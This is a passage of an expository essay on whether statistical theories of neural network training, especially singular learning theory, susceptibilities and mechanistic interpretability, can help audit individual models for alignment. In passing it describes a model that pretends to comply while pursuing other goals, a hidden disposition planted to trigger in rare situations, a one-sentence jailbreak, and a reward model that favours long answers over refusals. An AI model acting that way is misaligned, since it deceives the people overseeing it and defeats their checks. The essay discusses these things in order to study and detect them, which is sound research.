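The comparison with a plant is weaker. A gardener who has never heard of DNA can be confident that a tomato seed will grow into a tomato plant, because earlier seeds of the same variety did. Not knowing the mechanism becomes dangerous when the variety or the conditions are new, and for AI systems both often are, since developers keep changing the models and giving them new kinds of work.

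### Auditing one network

*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2026, makes this argument against learning mechanics. Pulse Augur, an aggregator of AI news, lists the reviewer's follow-up post under the name LawrenceC. He sees "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network" in learning mechanics, and even less hope of a rigorous tool for auditing one. He thinks Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. He accepts hyperparameter transfer as an exception, but adds that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with simple toy models.

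A few days later, he wrote that he had been a bit too harsh. He had read more about the theory of very wide networks and decided that it was a real tradition with cumulative results. But he still thought that a theory of which features a network learns was far from established, so his point about particular networks did not change.

"No hope" is an unproven judgement about what the programme is trying to do. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among their goals, and they argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that no one can clearly describe. That seems right, but a regulator deciding whether a company may release a certain model needs to know about that model, and a good general description of how networks learn would help only indirectly.

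*Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), a LessWrong post, recommends looking for universal principles in language models, alongside the usual work of taking them apart into features and circuits. It suggests that a physicist's dream would be a second law of thermodynamics for these models. One commenter objected that safety measures usually act locally, for example by adjusting a reward in training or steering a model while it runs. The commenter thought a quantity like the entropy of the whole network would almost certainly be too coarse to guarantee that the next token is harmless.

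The commenter also expected alignment failures to come from narrow exploits and odd correlations rather than from one number drifting past a threshold. They argued that if a single rhyming sentence can get past a leading model's safety training, then a method that averages over millions of parameters to reach one number is "by construction, blind to the event we need to prevent".

An average misses an event only when the event leaves it more or less unchanged, so it is too strong to say that aggregates miss jailbreaks "by construction". A thermometer reading is an average over an enormous number of molecules, and doctors use it to detect infections because infections tend to raise it. Similarly, a researcher could average a network's internal activity while it processes one suspicious prompt and check whether the result is unusual. The objection is much stronger against averages over all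 inputs, such as loss, since one rhyming jailbreak among millions of ordinary prompts will hardly affect them. Against other aggregates, it rests on a guess that jailbreaks leave them unchanged.

In reply, *Interpretability through two lenses* explained that it did not mean the "second law" literally. The phrase stood for a principle that could guide research without being very precise or practical, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. This concedes more than necessary, because the second law of thermodynamics is both precise and practical.

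### The boiler

The best reply to the sceptics is that engineers certify boilers without tracking any molecules of steam. The argument against aggregate laws would seem to apply to boilers too, because a boiler is a single object, its failures are rare, and one failure can kill people.

It works because bursting depends on pressure, which is itself an aggregate quantity. In a cylinder of radius $r$ with a thin wall of thickness $t$, steam at a pressure $p$ above that of the surrounding air stretches the wall with a stress of

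$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{t}.$$

In a boiler with a radius of half a metre, a wall 10 millimetres thick and a pressure of one million pascals, the stress in the wall is 50 million pascals. Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at around 250 million, so this boiler has a wide safety margin. Two boilers of the same build at the same pressure contain quite different arrangements of molecules, but the differences do not affect whether they burst.

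Thermodynamics also shows that some things are impossible. No engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives off waste heat at temperature $T_c$ can turn more than a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of the heat into work. For steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third. If someone claims that their design reaches one half, we can reject it without looking at the drawings. The limit holds for every individual engine, including those not yet built, so we can sometimes use a theory of aggregates to reach a firm conclusion about a particular machine.

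A comparable limit on networks might show that a system is too weak to do a certain kind of harm. This would be valuable, but a weak system is not necessarily aligned.

The rarity of failures is also a reason to want a theory. In the 2018 discussion, one of Ngo's opponents pointed out that cars might explode too rarely for a manufacturer to discover the problem through affordable testing. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. The same commenter mentioned cryptography, where theorists cannot prove most encryption systems secure outright. They can show that many different systems are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true, which is much better than relying on separate tests of each system.

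A boiler inspector also needs to know how much pressure the boiler can withstand. A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* noted that almost anything can behave like a gas, whereas fatigue and fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular sample. In the simplest theory of brittle fracture, the stress a cracked plate can bear is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length, so a crack four times as long halves the pressure the boiler can take. Inspectors therefore look for flaws in each boiler, and may also fill it with water at well above its working pressure. A sound boiler that passes this test should also hold at lower pressures, at least until it corrodes or wears. There is no obvious equivalent for a language model, because no one knows how to rank prompts so that passing the hardest one guarantees passing the rest.

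Even so, a crack is far larger than an atom, and an inspector can find it without knowing where the atoms are. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes a similar point about neural networks. It argues that a complete understanding of AI systems down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable, and that real systems tend to have modularity and scale separation. Modularity means that a system's parts work fairly independently, and scale separation means that what happens at a large scale depends on only a few features of what happens at much smaller ones. It is unknown whether harmful dispositions come from structures of some intermediate size, but if they do, someone could inspect a particular network for them without following every weight.

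The dispute therefore turns on whether misalignment depends on any aggregate quantity, in the way that bursting depends on pressure. The sceptics make a good case that average loss is not such a quantity. They have not shown that there is none, and their opponents have not yet named one. Five questions of fact bear on whether anyone could:

1. Do the individual computations in a large network really lack a compact account, or has nobody found it yet?
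2. Does a smooth loss curve reveal anything about the computations beneath it?
3. If a network's loss is predictable, is its behaviour predictable too?
4. Do the behaviours that matter for safety follow aggregate laws of their own?
5. When can a law about averages support a conclusion about one particular system?

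## The case for a statistical theory that reaches internal structure

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) think they know where to look for an aggregate quantity on which misalignment depends. In *You Are What You Eat*, they propose singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, as part of the foundation for a science of alignment. Learning mechanics, by contrast, leaves questions of meaning to other fields. Singular learning theory has a free energy, as thermodynamics does, with one term that resembles energy and another that resembles entropy. The researchers hope to learn from the shape of the loss around a trained network what has formed inside it and how the training data produced it.

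### Many weights, one function

Statisticians call neural networks singular because different settings of their parameters can give the same function. In a simple statistical model, such as a straight line, every setting gives a different function. When a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the network's output. Two neurons in the same layer can also swap places, provided their connections move with them, so a single layer of 200 neurons has about $10^{375}$ equivalent arrangements.

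Swapping neurons only produces separate copies of the same solution. The theory is more concerned with continuous changes to the parameters that barely affect the loss, because these determine the volume of nearby settings that are almost as good. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and its loss exceeds the minimum by $K$. If $K = u^2 + v^2$, the data determine both parameters, and the settings with $K$ below some small $\varepsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of $K = (u+v)^2$, where an increase in one parameter can cancel a decrease in the other. The settings with $K$ below $\varepsilon$ then form a strip whose area is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller reduces the disc's area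 a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold.

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, is the exponent in this relation. The volume of weight settings within $\varepsilon$ of a solution's loss shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The disc has $\lambda = 1$ and the strip has $\lambda = \tfrac12$. In general, a direction along which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes one half, a direction along which it rises as the fourth power contributes one quarter, and a completely free direction contributes nothing. If the data pinned down all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small in the ordinary way, its coefficient would be 62 million, and any freedom lowers that number. So the coefficient measures complexity by counting the parameters that are really in use.

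Training rarely finds the lowest possible loss, so the coefficient must be defined at whatever minimum the network has reached. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains how to extend the definition to such local minima, and adds that a smooth change of coordinates does not alter the coefficient. Sharpness does depend on the coordinates. If you measure a weight in units half as large, the curvature along it falls to a quarter, although the network is the same.

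### Free energy

Most of Watanabe's results are about Bayesian learning, where no program moves the weights step by step. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, $\varphi(w)$, which spreads probability over all weight settings, and then multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples seen and $L(w)$ is the average loss on them. The total for a region around one solution is

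$$Z = \int e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than $1/n$ add almost nothing to this total. The remaining settings fill a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, from the definition of $\lambda$ with $\varepsilon = 1/n$. So $Z$ is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and the free energy, $F = -\log Z$, is

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n ,$$

with natural logarithms and smaller terms left out. Here $L$ is the loss at the solution itself. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term is a penalty for error, which grows in proportion to the number of samples. The second is a penalty for complexity, which grows much more slowly.

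In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and a substance held at a fixed temperature settles into the state with the lowest free energy. Here, the term $nL$ corresponds to energy, and the number of samples acts as the inverse of temperature. The entropy is $-\lambda\log n$, the logarithm of the volume of good weights around the solution. Water molecules have lower energy in ice and higher entropy in liquid water, so water is liquid when warm and freezes when cold. Similarly, as the number of samples grows, the loss matters more relative to the volume of good weights around a solution.

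### Two solutions change places

Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda = 10$, and a complex one has $\lambda = 50$ but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The simple solution pays a penalty of $0.01n$ for its extra loss, and the complex one pays $40\log n$ for its extra complexity:

| Samples | Penalty for extra loss | Penalty for extra complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | Simple |
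| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | Simple |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | Complex |

The two penalties are equal when $n/\log n = 40/0.01 = 4{,}000$, which happens at about 42,600 samples. The change is abrupt, like freezing. Around that point, about 500 more samples shift the odds from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one for the complex one.

If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. Even a difference of 1 gives odds of a thousand to one after a thousand samples and a million to one after a million. More data of the same kind makes the simpler solution more probable, whether or not it is the one the developers intended.

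The same arithmetic applies to the rare fault considered earlier, which raised the average loss by 0.00001 nats. If avoiding the fault takes 40 extra units of $\lambda$, the faulty solution remains more probable until about 72 million samples. If the training data never triggers the fault, the two solutions have equal loss, and no number of samples will make the fault-free one more probable.

### Why testing may not be enough

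Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base an argument about alignment on this. Developers try to align a model mainly by choosing its training data, including examples of good answers and human judgements of which of two answers is better. But many settings of the weights reach almost the same loss on those data, and some of them may do the task in a different way. Tests don't show this difference, because they record what a network did and not how it arrived at its answer. Such networks would agree on the training data and on similar tests but could behave differently in new situations, as experiments on networks with equal scores confirm.

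They compare AI development to industrial chemistry. An AI engineer chooses the ingredients and conditions and reaches the target loss that scaling laws predict, but a chemical manufacturer also knows the product's properties in advance.

The free-energy formula gives them a reason to expect the differences to be harmful. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A rule of thumb that fits most of the training examples could be much simpler, so training might produce the rule of thumb even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. They worry that compressing a model to run on a phone makes this worse, since compression sacrifices some accuracy for simplicity.

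The conclusion about testing seems right, and it doesn't depend on singular learning theory, since the sucralose example also supports it. The claim that the wrong solution will tend to be the simpler one is much less secure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make it plausible, but they don't compare measured coefficients for an aligned and a misaligned system. Doing what the user asks might instead be simpler than pretending to do it while working towards something else.

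They also answer two objections to their project. The first is that developers may not need a theory, because machine learning has come this far without one. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but accidents at higher pressures and temperatures led to government investigations and made a deeper theory necessary. This is a good reason to want some theory of neural networks, though it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand at all. In response, they point to the meaningful features that interpretability researchers have found in large language models, and recall that the inside of a star once seemed inaccessible too. But they concede that the amount of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

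### Stages of training

To use the theory on a real network, someone has to measure $\lambda$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate,

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $w^*$ is the trained network's weights and $\langle L\rangle$ is the average loss over weight settings drawn at random nearby. The draws favour settings with low loss, to a degree set by $\beta$, and an extra term pulls them back towards $w^*$. The usual way to make the draws is gradient descent with random noise added.

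The estimate works because of equipartition, as in the thermodynamics of training. Each direction along which the loss rises quadratically adds the same $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss, so multiplying the total by $n\beta$ gives one half for each such direction, which matches the definition of $\lambda$.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate through the training of small transformers. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, such models learn in a fairly regular order, starting with common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later more complex abilities such as matching nested brackets and induction. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "Art" after the next "Prior". Ji and colleagues say the coefficient's path over training marks the stages of learning. This is impressive because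 the coefficient is calculated without looking for any circuit. But it shows only that something has changed, so researchers have to examine the model's behaviour and its parts to find out what.

Liam Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off in the formula more directly. They trained transformers to predict the next value in sequences of examples that followed a linear rule. Training first approached a solution that generalised, which had the lower estimated coefficient, and then moved to one that relied on memorisation, which had the higher. A Bayesian learner should favour them in the same order as its number of samples increases. This is a counterexample to the idea that simplicity is always the danger, because the simpler solution, which training left behind, was the one that generalised.

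### Susceptibilities

We cannot tell from a single coefficient for the whole network which part has changed. To find out, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed another idea from physics, susceptibility, which is how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. In their version, the network is the material and the field is a small shift in the data, such as mixing some legal text or computer code into the general text.

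They measure how this affects one attention head, a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Let $\phi$ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Mixing in a small fraction $h$ of new data changes the loss from $L$ to $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. This multiplies the probability of each weight setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, up to a constant, and so shifts the average of $\phi$ by about $-n\beta h\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$. Dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the susceptibility:

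$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Researchers can estimate it from random variation around the existing weights, without retraining the model on the new data. Physicists can use the same relation to predict how a magnet will respond to a weak field, based on its fluctuations when there is no field.

The new data can be as small as one token in its context. Once we subtract the head's average, a negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that make this token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, which suggests the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests the head hinders that prediction.

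Baker and colleagues calculated these numbers for all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then looked for the patterns that accounted for most of the variation. One pattern, shared by every head, accounted for 95.3 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99.1 per cent in the second, and seemed to reflect how text divides into words. The next accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated eleven of the heads from the five in the induction circuit, which three of the same researchers had helped to identify in an earlier paper. The same separation appeared in all four training runs examined. A third pattern was less clear, but three of the five heads that stood out in it were known to help match brackets.

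This is evidence that the method reaches internal structure, but the test was easier than the one an auditor would face. The researchers had a known circuit to compare with, and it showed up in a pattern that accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. An auditor searching for an unknown and possibly harmful circuit would have to work out which of many faint patterns to take seriously.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters in the susceptibilities of a model with 14 million parameters, and about half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation, starting from a desired change inside the model and working out which training data to give more or less weight. Reweighting the data this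 way sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a small transformer trained to balance parentheses, where two different algorithms both reached low loss, it could also steer training towards either one by targeting their learning coefficients. This is a small example of the problem that worries Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, in which loss does not distinguish between two solutions.

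### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The free-energy formula describes which solution is most probable for a Bayesian learner, but large networks are trained by gradient descent, which starts from one random point and follows the slope. It might never come near the solution with the lowest free energy. The formula also omits the step size, which experiments by Cohen and colleagues found can strongly affect how sharp a solution is.

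Advocates have a good reply for part of the theory. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a "local Bayesian model", which covers only the neighbourhood of the weights that training found. The coefficient and the susceptibilities describe that neighbourhood regardless of how training reached it.

This reply doesn't help with predictions about which solution training will find. *Patterning* explicitly assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Carroll's experiment supports that assumption in one small case, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection between the theory and the stages of ordinary training conjectural. The measurements are therefore better supported than the argument that made the theory look relevant to alignment, which is that training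 will prefer a simple, misaligned solution.

### What the coefficient leaves out

The coefficient is a single number, and it can leave out what matters most about a component. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model's output is $s\theta$ plus noise, and the trained value of $\theta$ is 1. The coefficient is one half whatever the value of $s$, but the effect of setting $\theta$ to zero is proportional to $s^2$, so it can be tiny or enormous. The coefficient reflects the number of constraints but not how much depends on each one. Advocates can answer that they now measure a separate coefficient for each component, along with thousands of susceptibilities. That addresses the objection to having only one number, but each of these numbers still has to be estimated.

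The coefficient is hard to estimate in large networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) checks sampling methods on networks whose coefficient theorists can calculate exactly, but the exact calculation becomes a bottleneck as some of these networks grow. Ji and colleagues instead checked the estimates against a known mechanism. They interfered with the internal activity of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to find the circuit it uses to match brackets, which has 26 components out of 144. When they removed the signals that keep track of open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random signals made almost no difference.

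They then estimated a coefficient for each component and ranked the components in two ways, by coefficient and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On natural text containing brackets, for which they had not identified the circuit, the correlation dropped to 0.16.

They also found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. Pulling the draws back strongly enough to keep them close made them reflect only the prior, not the loss. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems by restricting the draws to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. But within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate,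 and the remainder did not reveal a component's role, so the part of the theory specific to singular models added little. The wide-ranging draws did detect when the model learned to track the distance to the last open bracket, which the local measures missed, so they may contain useful information that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

### The need for a theory of the data

Much of the mathematics that physicists apply to neural networks, including the free-energy formula, is the same whether the network learns from sensible text or from gibberish. The formula depends on the data only through $L$ and $\lambda$, which researchers have to measure after training. A critic could say that the formula doesn't describe what makes a language model intelligent or dangerous.

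$\lambda$ depends on the data, and susceptibilities link particular patterns in the data to particular parts of the network. This is a clear advance on loss curves, but these links are easier to measure than to predict. No one can work out in advance from a collection of text which solutions it allows, what their coefficients are and how each would behave in a new situation. That would require a theory of the data, as would predicting the exponents of scaling laws. Reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly rely on, makes this harder because the model's own actions help determine what data it sees.

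### The nearest result to alignment

No published experiment with these tools appears to have identified a misaligned model. The closest result concerns a well-known bias in reward models, which are networks that score answers so that developers can use the scores to train chatbots. Many reward models give higher scores to longer or more elaborately formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong.

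In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to correct this in a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They used a benchmark with an easy part, where the correct answer has the more impressive style, and a hard part, where the wrong answer does. They estimated how each of 74,508 training examples affected the loss on each part, then reweighted the examples and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on the hard part and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on the easy part, as one would expect if the model had been using style as a clue. Overall accuracy barely changed, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

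The method also helped to explain its worst side effect, a 44-point drop in accuracy on easy comparisons where the prompt sounded alarming but was harmless, and the model should have preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. Restoring those examples to their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The new weights also worked in other models of the same family. A model with 27 billion parameters gained 13.6 points on the hard part, but a model from a different family gained only 2.8.

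Direct estimates have reached models with 9 billion parameters, about an eighth the size of Chinchilla. Ji and colleagues cite work on the coefficient itself in models with up to 6.9 billion. The susceptibilities for the reward model took about 2,000 hours of computation on B200 chips. A rival method that needs no retraining achieved a similar gain of 13.2 points on another model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have little theoretical control over their sampling, and that they changed the data far more than the theory allows, since it assumes a small shift. They also used the same benchmark to define the bias and measure the improvement.

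The last point is the most serious for alignment. The researchers knew from the benchmark's examples which bias to look for, but a developer who suspects a hidden disposition has no such examples. A harder test would take several models with the same scores, one of them secretly trained to misbehave in a rare situation, and check whether the susceptibilities can be used to identify it.

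## Whether the individual computations lack a compact account

People who call neural networks irreducibly complex may mean that the only way to find out what a network will do is to run it, that the network has no short description, or that it has no description in concepts people already use. A network can be irreducible in one of these senses and quite simple in another, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

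### Shortcuts, short descriptions and familiar concepts

Rule 30 is a system that repeatedly replaces a row of black and white cells with a new row. A cell in the new row is black when exactly one of two things was true in the old row: its left-hand neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour was. This short rule describes the system completely, but nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps without working through more or less all the steps in between.

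A list of a million coin tosses is the reverse. Anyone can look up a given toss in one step, but the list almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Short programs are so few that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* Any successful compression of a network puts an upper limit on its complexity, so finding a compact account settles the question for that network, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Irreducibility is therefore hard to prove, and much of the evidence for it consists of failed attempts to explain a network.

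A compact account of a network has to be short, but it also has to let you predict what the network does. A brief training script and a random seed can reproduce every weight of a small network trained on arithmetic, but you learn little from them about what the network does until you run the script.

For a single prompt, the lack of a shortcut hardly matters, because running the network takes little compute. But a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to run one by one. Someone who wants to know whether a system is aligned therefore needs a description that covers a great many prompts at once.

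### Wolfram's argument from minimal models

*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, published by the physicist Stephen Wolfram in August 2024, makes a sweeping case against compact accounts. Wolfram replaced neural networks with systems simple enough to draw. In one of them, each cell in a grid follows one of two rules that determine whether it turns black or white. Training switches the rule at a random cell and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. The goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps.

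Training succeeded, and different sequences of flips led to different solutions. A few were simple, but most looked as if they just happened to work, with no mechanism that an engineer would recognise. Wolfram could easily build a simple solution by hand if he put a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but training usually didn't produce it. He saw the same thing in a grid that learned to compute a numerical function after 50,000 flips.

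He concludes that training picks out computations that happen to fit the goal rather than constructing mechanisms, much as someone might build a wall from stones found lying around, with no deeper reason for the pattern in the wall. He expects "pockets" of reducibility, where simple laws hold as they do for gases, but sees no guarantee that these laws will concern anything we care about. He also thinks we can guarantee a system's behaviour in advance only if we restrict it to reducible computations, which would take away much of its power.

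The strongest part of the argument is that training missed a simple solution. A simple solution to a task helps explain a network only if training finds it. The rest of the argument is weaker. Wolfram looked at pictures of the solutions and judged most of them inexplicable, but failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists. His training method also puts no pressure on the solution to be simple, whereas engineers often add weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. And surviving for exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal, so it isn't obvious that it has the kind of structure a network can exploit in grammar or arithmetic.

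### Facts that cannot be compressed

The incompressibility of stored facts is close to proven, because experimenters can make the facts up at random. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits to specify, and a birth city drawn from 200 takes 7.6. With the university, subject of study, employer and pronoun, each person takes about 48 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then used a network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must be storing.

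The networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a network the size of GPT-2 small could hold the details of about five million people. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of random tokens and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels. In all these experiments capacity grows in proportion to model size, which is a reasonably good aggregate law, but the constant clearly depends on the set-up.

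None of this shows that the network's algorithms are incompressible. The contents of a telephone directory have no short description, but one sentence explains how to look up a number. A network with five million random biographies in its weights might retrieve all of them by the same method, in which case the only long part of its description would be the list of facts.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to separate facts from skills in real models with 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure researchers and institutions. The answers are facts that a model cannot work out, such as a founding year. By one estimate, models' general capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. But across 100 open models, Li found no clear improvement in factual knowledge in newer models of a given size.

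We would expect this if developers can compress skills but not facts. But Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may exaggerate how closely knowledge is tied to size. Also, a skill that used to need 70 billion parameters and now needs 7 billion is still far from having a compact account.

### Networks that people have explained

The best-known compact account is of a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. Around 10,000 passes through the data later, it began to get nearly all the remaining sums right, a delayed jump known as grokking. The jump didn't happen without regularisation,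 such as weight decay.

The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by a sine and a cosine. It then combines the two inputs with the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

and the matching one for the sine, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$. Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

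$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. With one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network used five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because the cosines all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

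This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others instead slightly improved its performance. A network with over 200,000 weights can therefore be described in a few lines of school trigonometry. Anyone can also predict its answers without running it, by adding the numbers.

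Multiplication on the same clock face looked much less tidy. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that these researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on this clock face, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is $3^2$ and 27 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5 = 243$, or 17 after subtracting 113 twice. None of the network's 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were sorted by exponent.

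This workshop paper has one author and covers one small task, but it directly shows the risk of judging complexity by eye, as Wolfram did. The network looked irreducible only to people using the wrong concepts. Nguyen knew which mathematics to try because he knew the task was multiplication, but nobody has such a hint for most of what a language model does.

Even for modular addition, networks learn different circuits when the training settings change, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes that they all implement a single abstract algorithm. If that is right, a network's circuits can vary with the accidents of training, as Wolfram would expect, and still share a higher-level explanation.

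Researchers have made some progress on language models as well. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. They could then trace how one network closes a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One part detects quotation marks and tells single from double, and another copies that information to the place where the quotation ends. The circuits for tasks like this were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar loss. But sparse networks take much more compute to train, and the researchers found it hard to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

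In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and drew attribution graphs, which show which internal features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

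The group reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts, and each graph explains only one, so the result does not mean that a quarter of the model's behaviour can be explained. There is no agreed way to count behaviours, so it is hard to say what share of a frontier model's behaviour anyone can explain.

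### Do different networks end up alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one has learned from images and another from text. If training picked out whatever happened to work, we might instead expect separately trained networks to have little in common inside.

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items, such as pictures for one and their captions for the other. Each network turns an item into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. One measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

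Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks get higher scores on many of these measures even when there is no real similarity between them. CKA finds more similarity by chance when the lists of numbers it compares are longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, the best match is the highest of 768 scores, so it can be high by chance.

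They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeating the whole comparison many times. If shuffled data rarely score above $\tau$, a real score $s$ becomes

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 shrinks to 0.17. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, on 1,024 images with text. The correlation between CKA and the ability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks come to agree about which items are close to one another but not about how close they are.

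In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the correction but object that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances, based on the shortest set of links that joins all the items. The number of links that two networks shared also increased with ability after the correction, so the agreement isn't just local.

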